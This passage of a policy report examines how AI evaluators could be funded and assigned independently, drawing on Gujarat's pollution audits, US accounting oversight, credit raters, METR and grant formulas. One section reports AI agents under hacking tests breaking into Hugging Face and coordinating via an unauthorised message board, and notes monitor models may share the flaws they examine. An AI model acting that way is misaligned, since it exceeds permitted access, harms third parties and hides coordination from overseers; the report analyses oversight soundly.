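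The evidence on individual parts is weaker. When pay for accuracy began in the second year, reported pollution in the new system rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation, while reports in the old system stayed flat. The timing is consistent with an effect of the pay, but something else could have changed at the same time. Auditors who had recently been back-checked also became more accurate at factories under the old system, perhaps because they realised their work there might be checked too.

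The researchers financed the pool with money they had raised for the study, so the experiment didn't test whether a pool financed by the factories would have worked as well. Factories forced to pay into a pool might have lobbied for lower fees or more lenient auditors.

Duflo and colleagues put the extra cost of the new system, including pollution equipment, at about $1,300 per factory and the benefits at $7,300. They call these numbers far from definitive because they rest on rough estimates of the harm from pollution. The experiment lasted only two years, and over a longer period the auditors might have colluded with the people who checked them.

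### Gujarat adopted the cheaper half

The regulator's leaders approved all the main changes in 2012, but the court also had to agree, so the reform didn't start until 2015. Software now randomly assigns an auditor to each factory across the state, and neither the factory nor the regulator can choose. The factories pay a fixed price for the audits, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* by J-PAL, the research network behind the experiment.

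In 2019 the regulator still hadn't introduced the back-checks. 3ie, a research funder that supported the experiment, reports in *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) that officials read the audit reports themselves instead of sending anyone to measure again. A former official said the regulator had adopted the feasible suggestions first and left the rest for later. 3ie suspects that a shortage of staff or money, or the influence of existing auditors, delayed the back-checks. J-PAL's account of the reform doesn't mention that they hadn't been introduced.

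This makes it hard to say how well the statewide system works. Factories can no longer shop for a lenient auditor, which is an improvement. But an auditor who skips the measurements and writes down a number just below the limit runs little more risk than before, and a factory can still offer a bribe. The 80% reduction therefore can't be assumed to hold in Gujarat today.

Two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, considered versions of the system but made no changes, partly because neither had an existing group of outside auditors. In August 2025 India's environment ministry issued national rules that also assign registered auditors at random, according to Vision IAS's *Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025* (2025). A designated agency certifies and oversees the auditors. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* warns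 that unclear authority and a lack of transparency could still undermine their credibility.

### How large must the penalty be?

Back-checks are expensive, so it is tempting to do only a few and punish liars severely. Suppose an auditor gains g from a false report, a back-check catches the lie with probability p, and the penalty is F. Lying doesn't pay if

pF > g, or F > g/p.

If the chance of being caught is one in five, the penalty for lying must be more than five times the gain. If the second examiner checks one report in five but notices only 70% of the lies in it, the chance of being caught falls to 14%, and the penalty must be more than seven times the gain. The US government repeats about one in a hundred nursing home inspections. At that rate, the penalty would have to be at least a hundred times the gain.

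In Gujarat, an auditor who invented the readings saved about 26,000 rupees in travel and laboratory costs. To deter this, the penalty would have had to exceed 130,000 rupees, nearly three times the fee for the audit. But the experiment had no stated penalty in its first year, and in the second the gap between the best and worst pay was only 17,500 rupees per audit. Money alone doesn't seem to explain why the auditors became so much more honest. They may have feared losing their certificates and all their future work, or found it easier to be honest once their pay no longer depended on a client.

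The same calculation is discouraging for AI if the developer chooses the auditor. Suppose a favourable report wins the auditor further contracts worth $5 million in profit. With a one-in-five chance of detection, the penalty would have to exceed $25 million to deter it, which a small testing firm couldn't pay. Once a fine is large enough to bankrupt the firm, raising it further adds no deterrence.

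A fund can deter auditors from lying for the developer in two ways. It can check their work more often, which is feasible because there are few advanced models. If it is certain to catch a lie, the penalty only needs to exceed what the auditor gains by lying. The fund can also reduce that gain by taking the choice of auditor away from the developer, who then can't offer future contracts as a reward. The developer could still offer a bribe or a well-paid job, but those are riskier for both sides than quietly renewing a contract.

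All this assumes that a second examiner can recognise a false report. In Gujarat, the second examiner could check a report by measuring the same chimney again. But an auditor of an AI developer can please the company without falsifying anything, by asking easy questions or accepting a weak explanation from its staff. To catch that, the second examiner would have to judge what a careful auditor should have asked.

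### Accountants still work for their clients

American accounting has a levy, but it pays the people who check the auditors and not the auditors themselves.

The energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after years of misleading accounts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned $52 million from Enron in 2000, more than half of it for work other than the audit. Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a non-profit corporation. The board decides which audit firms may audit listed companies, inspects samples of the firms' work and can fine the firms. Listed companies fund most of its budget through a compulsory fee based on their market value, and brokers pay the rest.

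Each company still pays its own auditor. The law requires a committee of independent directors to hire the auditor, so that the managers who prepare the accounts don't also choose who examines them. Congress also limited the other services an auditor may sell to a company it audits. But Duflo and colleagues note that Congress rejected a requirement for companies to change auditors regularly, although three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, had supported one.

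The prospect of inspection by the oversight board seems to make auditors more willing to give a paying client bad news. Some countries long refused to let the board's inspectors in. Phillip Lamoreaux found in 2016 that foreign auditors the board could inspect were more likely than those it couldn't to warn that a client might go out of business, and to report weaknesses in the client's financial controls.

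The inspectors still found that in about 46% of the audits they examined in 2023, the auditor hadn't gathered enough evidence for its opinion. They choose audits that are more likely to have problems, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. An auditor's lack of evidence also doesn't mean that the company's accounts were wrong.

This would be the easiest arrangement to introduce for AI. Developers would keep their contracts with auditors, and a levy would fund an inspector with the power to see the audit files and ban bad auditors. But auditors would still want to keep developers as clients, so the inspector would have to be good enough to outweigh that incentive.

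### The bond raters

Credit-rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. The seller of a bond usually pays for its rating. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks could show a package of mortgages to several agencies and hire whichever promised the best rating.

Research supports the suspicion that the payments mattered. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia that compared ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency had more business at stake. Griffin and Tang found that, within a single agency, the team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the more business-minded team that issued them.

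In 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, reached an agreement with credit rating agencies that required banks to pay them upfront, so that a bank couldn't collect several opinions and pay only for the one it liked. Upfront payment protects an agency's fee for one review, but it doesn't stop a bank from taking its next bond to a friendlier agency.

Senator Al Franken proposed a more radical change, in which a board overseen by the SEC, with investors in the majority, would assign an agency to give the first rating to each complicated bundle of loans. The seller would still pay for that rating and could buy others, but investors would always have one from an agency the seller hadn't picked. The Senate voted for this by 64 to 35 in May 2010.

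The final law weakened the proposal. It required the SEC to study the idea and then set up such a system unless something else would work better. The SEC's staff published the study in 2012, and the SEC held a public discussion the next year, but it never created the board.

Critics of Franken's plan reasonably objected that an agency that gets work from a board regardless of quality has less reason to improve, and that investors may think the government vouches for the ratings. A board that rewards accuracy has to wait years to see which bonds fail. Gujarat's researchers could measure accuracy within two weeks, but the disaster an AI audit concerns may never happen, even if the auditor was careless.

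### An evaluator that refuses fees

METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI systems and has worked with several of their developers, takes no payment from AI companies. Most of its income comes from donations. Its supporters include Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation, people at the trading firm Jane Street, the UK's AI Security Institute, and the Audacious Project, a funding initiative at the conference organisation TED. METR names these supporters but not the amounts they gave. It also earns a small part of its income by advising the European Commission's AI Office.

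METR doesn't accept donations from employees of the leading AI companies either. Elizabeth Barnes, its founder, once described a looser and apparently older rule that allowed such gifts if they didn't come from senior decision-makers and made up less than half of METR's funding. The stricter rule costs METR money, because people who work at AI companies are often rich and worried about AI. But an organisation that got 40% of its budget from the staff of the companies it examines would have trouble convincing outsiders that it was independent.

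In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 700 agents had taken part in the attack after using an unauthorised message board.

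OpenAI paid no fee for this work, but it set the period under investigation and limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty. It could also remove any non-public information from the published report, except a general description of the investigation's terms. In its own statement at the top of the report, METR said that OpenAI had not removed anything important without saying so.

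METR wanted to keep a good relationship with OpenAI and didn't want to discourage other companies from inviting investigators. It acknowledges that these concerns influenced its judgment in drafting, editing and negotiating over redactions, but it stands by its conclusions. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed risks at several companies, METR also admits that it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main assessment.

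The Hugging Face report was still embarrassing for OpenAI, so needing access clearly didn't silence METR. But METR felt the pressure even though it had no fee to lose. If a pool paid every evaluator but developers could still decide whom to let in, much of the pressure would remain.

### The $400,000 that wasn't a payment

METR also accepted free credits for OpenAI's models and estimates that it used about $400,000 worth in the investigation. The researchers had over a thousand very long records of what the agents did, too much to read, so they had their own AI agents do much of the analysis. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) points out that the model they used was from the same family as one that had taken part in the attack.

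An evaluator comes to rely on credits, even though they look less troubling than cash because nobody can pocket them. Suppose the three researchers had each worked on the case for a month at a cost of $30,000. The credits would have been worth more than four times as much as their time. A fund that paid only their salaries would have covered less than a fifth of the total and left OpenAI to cover the rest.

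The company can also stop the credits at any time, or limit how many questions an evaluator may send per minute. OpenAI gave METR unusually high limits, without which the analysis would have been much slower. An evaluator can notice how useful such favours are without being threatened. Its questions also pass through the company's computers, so the company could in principle see what the evaluator is looking for. If the model doing the analysis tends to overlook the same bad behaviour as the model under investigation, the evaluator may miss it too.

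A theft at METR gives an idea of how many credits its experiments use. An attacker stole a key to one of its accounts and over three weeks used up about $600,000 worth of credits that a developer had given METR for free. METR didn't notice at first, partly because its own experiments also use enormous amounts (METR, 2026).

Philanthropy can replace some of this. Epoch AI, a non-profit that studies trends in AI, lists in *Funders* a $600,000 grant from Coefficient Giving for computing in July 2026 and $22.7 million of general support that October. An evaluator with such a grant can buy credits from any company, or rent computers and run an openly available model on them, but it still needs the developer's permission to test a model that isn't on sale.

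The law could also require developers to supply a fixed amount of computing to whichever auditor the fund appoints. This would cost a developer less than the list price, because it runs the service itself. More importantly, the developer couldn't reduce the amount after a bad report.

### Who hires the auditor under the new AI laws?

In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two California laws on AI auditing. SB 813 sets standards for "independent verification organisations", and a state agency must start certifying them by 1 January 2028. AB 1405 creates a registry of evaluators. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* reports that Newsom also asked a group of experts to advise by November on whether evaluators should work inside the leading AI companies and what counts as an adequate audit.

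Certification and registration settle who may work as an evaluator, but they don't by themselves stop a developer from choosing and paying the most lenient one. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the state legislator behind the registry, worries about this and says evaluators have told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in". California has so far built something like the licensing half of the American accounting system. How much it achieves will depend on whether the state also rechecks evaluators' work and withdraws certificates from those who do it badly.

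SB 315, the Illinois law that made outside audits compulsory, gives auditors a steady market and prevents a developer from cancelling its audits after a bad one. But a court order also made audits compulsory in Gujarat, and while factories hired the auditors, it mainly created a market for cheap, reassuring reports. Illinois could avoid the same result by appointing the auditors itself or by having someone else repeat part of their work.

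The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would write testing requirements into federal law. Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, supports it, and the Democrat Ted Lieu called for a committee vote in September 2026. A federal law would be the best place for a pool, because a developer that dislikes one state's levy could threaten to move its business to another state. But a testing requirement alone wouldn't create a pool. The bill would also have to specify who appoints the examiner, who can dismiss them and who sets the fee.

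Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, wants companies and governments to pool the money that pays evaluators, and cites the bond raters as a warning. Anthropic, one of the companies that would have to pay, has endorsed the idea. More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators have signed a letter asking companies to rely on evaluators with full editorial control and to give several groups at once the same access as the companies' own safety staff. If several groups see the same evidence, a developer gains less by favouring one of them.

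Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology says that when audits are compulsory, companies that want only to satisfy the law tend to do the minimum, and assessors then find it harder to win support for deeper changes. The Hugging Face investigation partly supports him. OpenAI invited METR back twice when the first data proved incomplete, and OpenAI's staff took time to explain things. An unfamiliar auditor sent by a pool might receive every document the law requires but very little help understanding them.

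### Who should fill the pool?

A levy on developers is the most obvious source of funding because it brings in money every year. It should rise with a developer's revenue or the computing power it uses for training, so that a start-up pays less than a large company. The amount must not depend on what the auditors find.

Suppose a pooled fund pays for ten audits a year at $2 million each, spends another $4 million repeating parts of them, and buys $400,000 of computing for each audit. The total is $28 million a year, or $5.6 million each if five developers share it equally. That would be a small expense for companies that spend billions on computers but a heavy one for a new developer, so cost is a better objection to a flat fee than to a levy that rises with a company's size.

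Companies can still try to capture a pool through politics, by lobbying for a smaller levy or for friendly people on its board. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the accounting oversight board and given its work to the SEC, but that provision was dropped in the Senate. A reserve worth a year or two of spending would give a pool some protection, and so would a board without an industry majority.

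A government regulator could run the pool and assign the auditors, and it has the legal authority to demand access. But a government may want its country's leading AI company to succeed, or may use that company's models itself. If the regulator also licenses models, a damning audit may show that it approved a dangerous one. An independent board that publishes how it chose each auditor would be safer, though slower to set up.

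Any pool will also struggle to find enough auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment. If only four organisations can examine an advanced AI model, and two have recently advised its developer, a random draw can only choose between the other two, and the developer can easily get to know both. Californian policy work shows how small the field is. Six of the people who wrote or advised on *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a study of how California should carry out its AI law, had changed jobs by the time it appeared. One had gone to Anthropic, one to OpenAI and two to Coefficient Giving. Such moves make it hard to find an auditor with no ties to either the companies or their main critics' funders, though they don't show that anyone's work was biased.

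Better pay would help. In Gujarat, the new system paid nearly twice the usual fee, and more auditors wanted to join than it had room for. An AI pool could also appoint each auditor for several years. Duflo and colleagues suggest that appointments longer than one year may be better when the auditor first has to learn the client's business. The developer shouldn't be able to end the appointment early, and a different organisation should do the back-checks.

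Insurers could also pay for audits. They have long inspected what they insure. The Hartford Steam Boiler company, founded in 1866, sold insurance against boiler explosions and sent its own engineers to examine the boilers. An insurer loses money if its inspector misses a crack, so it may have a stronger incentive to find faults than an auditor hired by the audited company.

Having insurers pay for audits works less well for very large disasters. Suppose an AI model has a 1% chance each year of causing $50 billion of damage, and the insurance pays at most $500 million. The expected damage is $500 million a year, but the insurer's expected loss is only $5 million. The insurer would never spend more than that on inspections, even if spending $50 million would remove the danger entirely. Insurers also have few past AI accidents on which to base a premium, and an insurer eager to win a big client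 may audit it less strictly. Insurers could usefully pay for audits that check for ordinary failures, such as a customer-service program that leaks private data.

Philanthropy has paid for much of METR's work. It can start immediately, without a new law, and it avoids company fees. But donors can lose interest, and they have opinions about AI that the public may not share. A donation also doesn't give an auditor the right to enter a company. Donors are probably most useful where a levy doesn't yet exist, or for back-checks that neither the companies nor the regulator wants to pay for.

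The source of the money matters less than the company's control over it. Gujarat's factories still pay for their audits, but they can't choose the auditor, bargain over the price or withhold the fee. A levy on AI companies could impose the same limits. The levy would have to fund back-checks from the first year, because Gujarat put them off and still hadn't started them four years into its reform.

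## How should the money be divided so that it adds to local effort?

An AI safety fund could divide its money among institutes by a formula, let them compete for it, or promise each contributing country that most of its contribution will come back as contracts. The choice affects who does the testing. It also affects how much testing the fund adds, because a government may cut its own spending once someone else is paying.

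### The Königstein key

The German states use a formula called the Königstein key to divide common costs and tasks, including the housing of asylum seekers. A state's tax revenue counts for two-thirds of its share and its population for one-third. A state with 6% of the country's tax revenue and 3% of its people therefore has a 5% share. The Gemeinsame Wissenschaftskonferenz's *Bekanntmachung des Königsteiner Schlüssels für das Jahr 2021* (2026) gives the official 2021 shares, including 15.65% for Bavaria and 0.96% for Bremen.

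Although the key gives heavy weight to tax revenue, a Land's economic strength hardly affects its share. Schmandt, Tielkes and Weinhardt point out in *Königsteiner Schlüssel verteilt Gelder und Aufgaben zwischen Bundesländern kaum nach Wirtschaftskraft* that the key uses revenue after the Länder have redistributed it among themselves, when the differences are nearly gone. An AI fund could make a similar mistake if it measured a country's own effort by its institute's total budget, because that total would include the fund's earlier grants.

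The key would also be a poor way to divide testing grants. Bremen's share of £100 million would be £960,000, enough for about six testers at £150,000 each. Six people can't cover biology, cyberattacks and deception properly, so a fund that divides its money by size must either set a minimum grant or ask small places to share an institute.

### The Medicaid formula

The American Medicaid programme uses a formula to set a matching rate rather than a fixed sum. According to MACPAC's *Medicaid Financing* (2025), the federal government works out each state's rate anew every year. Its share of most medical costs is

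1 − 0.45 × (local income ÷ average income)²,

where income means income per person. Congress also set a floor of 50% and a ceiling of 83%. Under the Department of Health and Human Services' *Federal Financial Participation in State Assistance Expenditures* (2025), the rates for fiscal 2027 run from 50% in ten states, including California and New York, to 77.32% in Mississippi.

The table applies the formula to three countries that each want a national AI institute costing £10 million a year.

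| Income per person, compared with average | Formula result | Rate after floor and ceiling | Fund pays | Government pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 83.8% | 83% | £8.3 million | £1.7 million |
| 100% | 55% | 55% | £5.5 million | £4.5 million |
| 140% | 11.8% | 50% | £5 million | £5 million |

The fund gives the poorest of the three governments £4.88 for every pound of its own, and the richest £1. The ceiling barely affects the poorest government, but the floor helps the richest a lot, since it would otherwise get only £1.18 million.

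The formula suits American states because their incomes are fairly similar. The rate varies only for states with incomes between about 61% and 105% of the average. Any state below that range would get 83%, and every state above it gets 50%. Incomes differ much more between countries, so an international fund that copied the formula would in practice have two rates, one for poor countries and one for rich ones. It would need wider limits or a gentler formula to treat a middle-income country differently from a very poor one.

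A high matching rate also doesn't guarantee a poor country much money, because the grant depends on what its institute spends. An institute that spends £40 million collects £20 million at a rate of 50%, while one that can afford only £2 million collects £1.66 million at 83%. A £100 million fund would have to cap the amount it matches for each country, or a few rich governments could use up most of it.

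### The best proposals win

The European Research Council, which funds researchers with EU money, has no national quotas. It chooses projects only for their scientific excellence and since 2011 hasn't scored the applicant's research environment. Most grants still go to institutions that were already strong. *ERC announces research grants worth €600 million*, published by Science|Business, reports that institutions in Germany, the UK, France and the Netherlands hosted more than half of the winners in one round, and that well-resourced institutions tend to win because they can attract the best researchers.

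The European Research Council's *Widening excellence* (2026) examines the countries that win few ERC grants. Greece, Portugal and the 13 countries that have joined the EU since 2004 have a quarter of its population but receive about 5% of the grants. Slovakia has won two grants, while Denmark, which has a similar population, has won 355.

Weaker science explains some of this, but probably not all. Estonia has about the same share of very highly cited papers as Denmark, yet its applicants succeed only half as often. Many universities in these countries have no office that helps with applications, and few researchers who have won a grant and could comment on a draft. The council offers mentoring and visits to successful teams. Of about 120 people who applied after mentoring, 13 (11%) won, as did eight (13%) of the 60 who applied after a visit. Success rates in their countries were 1% to 7%.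 People who seek out a mentor are probably stronger applicants, so the help may account for only part of the difference.

Competition may also encourage governments to spend more. More than ten of the weaker countries have set up funding schemes inspired by the council, and more than 15 have programmes to support applicants and pay for good proposals that the council couldn't fund. But some of this money also comes from the EU. Lithuania, for instance, drew €6 million for its applicants from the EU's regional development fund. In Times Higher Education's *ERC grants analysis reveals research strengths of European countries*, the council's president, Maria Leptin, calls its spending "a drop in the ocean" and says national governments have to train their own young researchers.

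For AI testing, some concentration is fine. If two institutes are much better than the rest at finding ways to make a model misbehave, they should probably do most of that research. Concentration becomes a problem when those institutes hire the others' staff and no one is left to check their results.

### What does a guaranteed return buy?

The European Space Agency (ESA) awards contracts to companies in each member country roughly in proportion to the country's contributions. It tracks this with an industrial return coefficient, which is a country's share of the weighted value of contracts divided by its share of contributions, according to ESA's *Industrial policy and geographical distribution*. If Belgium paid 5% of the budget and its companies won 4.6% of the weighted contract value, its coefficient would be 0.92. European Spaceflight's *ESA Director General Reaffirms Geo-Return Policy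 as “Fundamental”* reports that the agency achieves coefficients between 0.9 and 0.95 for all members over five years.

The rule's attraction is political, because it helps national politicians justify paying for a joint programme, as Zervos (2018) explains in *European Policies and the Space Industry Value Chain*. Eurospace, the industry association, finds it hard to imagine what could replace the public money that the rule secures (*Towards an evolution of the ESA Geographical Return*). In November 2025 ESA members pledged a record €22.1 billion for three years, 17% more than in 2022 after inflation, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *ESA Member States Pledge Record Level of Funding* (2025). But the rule had been in place for decades, so it can't by itself explain why pledges rose that year. European Spaceflight's *Exploration and the UK Emerge as the Biggest Losers of CM25* (2025) reports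 that the UK reduced its contribution at the November meeting under the same rule.

Nobody has published a good estimate of what the rule costs. In 2011, outside auditors looked for savings on the Ariane 5 rocket that would leave the rule in place, and the head of its main contractor told SpaceNews that they had found perhaps 5%. ESA's director-general said that much larger savings were possible if governments dropped the rule, but the agency kept the audit secret. CEPS's *Building a European competitive edge in space* (2026) reports that ESA takes about 33 weeks to process a contract and NASA 18. National quotas may well add to the delay, though the two agencies differ in many other ways.

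Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, called for an end to the rule in a 2024 report, according to European Spaceflight's *EU Report Advocates for Scrapping ESA Geo-Return Policy*. ESA has instead proposed to relax it for some programmes under an approach it calls "fair contribution". The agency first picks the best suppliers, and governments then set their contributions to match what their companies won. This lets ESA choose suppliers without a quota, but a government whose companies lose has less reason to pay.

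A guaranteed return would do even less for AI testing than for rockets. Pooling money lets European countries build a heavy rocket that none could easily afford alone, but a country can afford its own AI tests. If Norway's ministry paid £5 million into a fund and expected £4.6 million back in contracts for its institute, it could cut the institute's budget by £4.6 million without leaving the institute worse off. The fund would then change who chooses the tests but not how many are run. A country too poor to contribute would get no contracts.

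### Do grants replace local money?

The Norwegian example illustrates the problem of additionality. To measure how much a grant adds, a researcher has to estimate what the recipient would have spent without it, because that figure doesn't appear in any accounts.

Simple economic theory predicts that a grant to a region will mostly lower local taxes. The grant makes residents richer, much as a tax cut would. If they want to spend 10p of each extra pound on public services, a £1 million grant should raise public spending by only £100,000, and the rest should reach them as lower taxes. Yet many studies found that American states' spending rose by far more than this after a grant, often by the full amount. Economists call this the flypaper effect because the money seems to stick where it lands.

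*The Flypaper Effect Unstuck* (Knight, 2000) suggests that the flypaper effect may be partly an illusion. A state whose voters care a lot about roads will spend more of its own money on them, and its politicians will also fight harder for federal road grants. A researcher who compares states will see high grants and high state spending together, even if the grants caused none of the spending.

*Endogenous Federal Grants and Crowd-out of State Government Spending* (Knight, 2002) gets around this by using differences in grants that came from the political power of each state's delegation in Congress. States with powerful delegations tend to get more highway money whether or not their voters want more roads. By this estimate, federal grants replaced state highway spending almost completely between 1983 and 1997. The method works only if a delegation's power affects state road spending through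 these grants alone. If powerful delegations also brought home other money, that money might have changed the state's road budget.

The Congressional Budget Office, which advises Congress, later found a much smaller effect. According to the Eno Center for Transportation's *CBO Finds One-Fourth of Federal Highway Funding Increases Offset by State/Local Cuts*, state and local governments typically spent 26 cents less of their own money on highway projects for each extra federal dollar, so total spending rose by 74 cents. Two careful studies of the same programme therefore suggest that a £100 million fund might raise total spending by anything from almost nothing to £74 million.

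A grant can replace local money without any visible cut in local spending. John Cogan and John Taylor argued that when the federal government sent states extra grants during the 2009 recession, the states mainly borrowed less. A ministry could do the same with a grant for AI testing, and there would be no cancelled project to reveal it.

### A quarrel over health aid

Health aid is closer to an international AI fund. In a 2010 study in *The Lancet*, Chunling Lu and colleagues estimated that governments in developing countries spent between 43 cents and $1.14 less of their own money on health for each dollar of health aid they received between 1995 and 2006. Aid to non-governmental organisations was associated with higher government spending. Governments' own health spending roughly doubled over the period, so the claim was that it would have grown faster without the aid to governments.

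Two years later Rajaie Batniji and Eran Bendavid argued that the data couldn't support this. The World Health Organization and the International Monetary Fund often gave conflicting figures for the same government's health spending. When Batniji and Bendavid left out the conflicting and extreme figures, they found no clear sign of displacement.

Lu and colleagues calculated a government's own health spending by subtracting the aid it had received from its total health spending, which caused another difficulty. If a government spends £100 million of its own and gets £20 million in aid, but only £10 million of the aid passes through its accounts, its recorded total is £110 million. Subtracting the full £20 million puts the government's own spending at £90 million, although it cut nothing. Errors like this can make aid appear to reduce local spending.

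Other researchers have since found displacement using different methods, so Lu and colleagues may have been broadly right. But a fund shouldn't rely on any one of these percentages. It could avoid the accounting problem fairly cheaply by recording each grant in the institute's published budget, on a separate line from the ministry's money. Free computing also needs its own line, valued at an agreed price.

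The risk also depends on how much a country already spends. In a country with no AI testing, the government has no funding to withdraw, so a grant will at first add nearly its full value to spending on testing. But if an institute already receives £50 million from its government, the ministry could cut its own funding by the amount of the grant without anyone noticing.

### Rules that protect local spending, and how to get around them

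A government that already spends enough can collect a matching grant without doing anything new, although one that spends nothing gets nothing. If a fund offers up to £2 million to match spending, whether new or old, an institute with a £10 million government budget already qualifies. American highway grants have this weakness, because states must pay a share of each project but many spend far more than the minimum anyway. GAO found in 2004 that state and local highway investment had grown faster than federal investment over the previous two decades.

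The fund could match only what a government spends on its institute above last year's level. This gives governments a reason to spend more, but it is unfair to countries that started early. A government that built up a £10 million institute at its own expense gets nothing until it spends more than that, while a neighbour that waited gets matching money from its first pound.

Governments can also make their share look larger than it is. Some American states have done this with taxes on hospitals. A state that gets 60% of its Medicaid spending back from the federal government might collect $40 million from its hospitals and raise their Medicaid payments by $100 million. The federal government reimburses $60 million, so the state has spent nothing from its other revenue and the hospitals are $60 million better off. Congress restricted these schemes in 1991 and again in 2025.

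A ministry could try a simpler version with an AI institute by giving it £5 million and charging it £2 million in rent for offices that used to be free. The institute reports £10 million of spending, the fund pays half, and the ministry's net contribution is only £3 million. An auditor would have to check what the institute pays its government as well as what the government pays the institute.

A maintenance-of-effort rule requires the recipient to keep spending at least as much of its own money as it did in some earlier year, or lose part of the grant. Under such a rule, American states have had to spend a Set percentage of their 1994 welfare spending each year since the 1996 reform. Congress didn't adjust the amount for inflation, and prices have more than doubled since 1994, so the requirement is now worth less than half as much. Some states have also counted spending by private charities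 towards the requirement.

Even an honest government can satisfy a maintenance-of-effort rule without adding anything. Suppose a ministry spends £3 million on its AI testing institute and plans to spend £5 million next year. If it gets a £2 million grant and keeps its own budget at £3 million, it has followed the rule, but the institute has the same £5 million it would have had without the grant. This is a serious weakness in a field where most governments would probably have increased their spending anyway.

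Setting the required level higher each year would help, but then a finance ministry might refuse to raise the institute's budget in a good year for fear of having to maintain it in a bad one. A sensible rule would base the required level on an average of several years, adjusted for inflation, and allow a temporary cut when the government is cutting everything else. The fund should also use base years that ended before it announces the grant, so that nobody can lower the baseline on purpose.

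### Block grants, project grants and fees

The form of a grant matters as well as its rules. A block grant is a fixed sum for a broad purpose, such as "AI testing". It lets an institute hire people for several years and respond when a new model behaves strangely. It is also the kind of grant that most easily lets a ministry cut its own funding, because it pays for much the same things as the ministry's money would have.

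A project grant is easier to monitor, because the fund can see whether the institute hired the three people in the proposal and wrote the software. But the institute may have planned to do the project anyway and moved its own money to something else. Applications also take staff time. If 50 teams each spend £10,000 worth of staff time applying for ten grants of £500,000 each, the applications cost 10% of the money awarded, and teams that get nothing bear most of that cost.

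If the fund pays a fixed fee for each evaluation, it pays only for finished tests. But like other payment by results, this rewards institutes for choosing easy tests. To counter this, the fund could set several fees or ask for bids on unusual tests.

Fees work better for repeat tests. The fund decides what to repeat and who repeats it, so the institute can't pick the easy cases. A British minister also has little reason to spend money on checking Singapore's results, so a fund that pays for such checks is unlikely to replace money a government would have spent anyway.

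### Dividing £100 million

Suppose a fund has £100 million a year to support ten national institutes, which together run 500 evaluations. It can give each institute the same fixed core grant, hold a competition for research projects, and pay £200,000 for each repeat test. In this example, the two strongest institutes win half of the research money, roughly as the European Research Council's experience suggests.

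We also assume that governments withdraw 40p of their own money for each pound of core money, 20p for each pound of research money, and nothing for repeat tests. These rates are guesses, though the 40p rate lies between the two estimates for American highways.

| Core / research / repeats (£ million) | Core grant per institute | Core and research money, each of the two strongest | Core and research money, each of the other eight | Evaluations repeated | Net addition to spending |
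|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 / 20 / 10 | £7 million | £12 million | £8.3 million | 10% | £68 million |
| 50 / 30 / 20 | £5 million | £12.5 million | £6.9 million | 20% | £74 million |
| 20 / 50 / 30 | £2 million | £14.5 million | £5.1 million | 30% | £82 million |

Moving money out of the core adds more to total spending, because it displaces less of what governments would have spent themselves. It also triples the share of evaluations that someone repeats. If a repeat always exposes a false report, the penalty needed to deter false reporting falls from ten times what the cheater gains to about three times.

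But the weaker institutes lose a lot. If a basic team costs £4 million a year, a £2 million core grant pays for half of it. Britain would cover the rest without much trouble. A poorer country might not, and its institute would have to keep winning competitive grants to pay its regular staff. If several such institutes closed, the fund would have too few independent laboratories to run the repeat tests it could pay for.

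The ranking also depends heavily on the guess about how much of their own money governments withdraw in response to core grants. If they withdrew none, the split with the largest core would add the most, at £96 million, compared with £94 million and £90 million for the other two. If they withdrew a pound for every pound granted, which is close to what Knight's highway results suggest, the additions would be £26 million, £44 million and £70 million, in the same order. A fund therefore needs to find out how governments respond before claiming that one split is better value.

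The fund doesn't have to give every institute the same core grant. Suppose each core team costs £5 million, and five of the countries qualify for the 50% Medicaid rate and five poorer ones for the 83% rate. The fund would pay £2.5 million towards each of the first five teams and £4.15 million towards each of the others, or £33.25 million altogether. That is £16.75 million less than the £50 million core in the middle row, enough for another 83 repeat tests. Each of the five poorer governments would pay the remaining £850,000 for its team.

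Lowering the 50% floor would save more. Without it, the formula would give a country with 140% of average income a rate of 11.8%, so the five rich countries would get only £590,000 each. But their governments would probably pay most of the fund's budget, and they might like the fund less if almost none of the money came back. Keeping the floor would cost about £9.6 million a year and act as a small version of ESA's guaranteed return.

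The middle split is a reasonable place to start, with core grants that depend on income and a maintenance-of-effort rule for the richer governments. The fund could then move money towards repeats if they keep producing different results, or back to core grants if institutes can't keep their testers.

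## What happens when a government withdraws money, access or permission to publish?

A government can stop paying its share of the £100 million a year, which would leave less to divide. It can also leave an institute's budget alone but block its access to the models it needs to test, or forbid it to publish what it finds. The United States stopped paying several international organisations in 2025 and 2026. News reports say that in 2026 it also asked companies to keep new models from British testers and told its own AI safety institute to stop publishing.

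### The largest donor leaves

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump ordered the United States to leave the World Health Organization (WHO). A 1948 resolution of Congress lets the country leave with a year's notice if it pays what it owes for the current year. It left in January 2026 without paying about $260 million in assessed contributions for 2024 and 2025. By then WHO had cut its planned budget for 2026 and 2027 from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion, and it expected to lose nearly a quarter of its staff by the middle of 2026. In January 2026, Trump also ordered the country to withdraw from 66 other international organisations.

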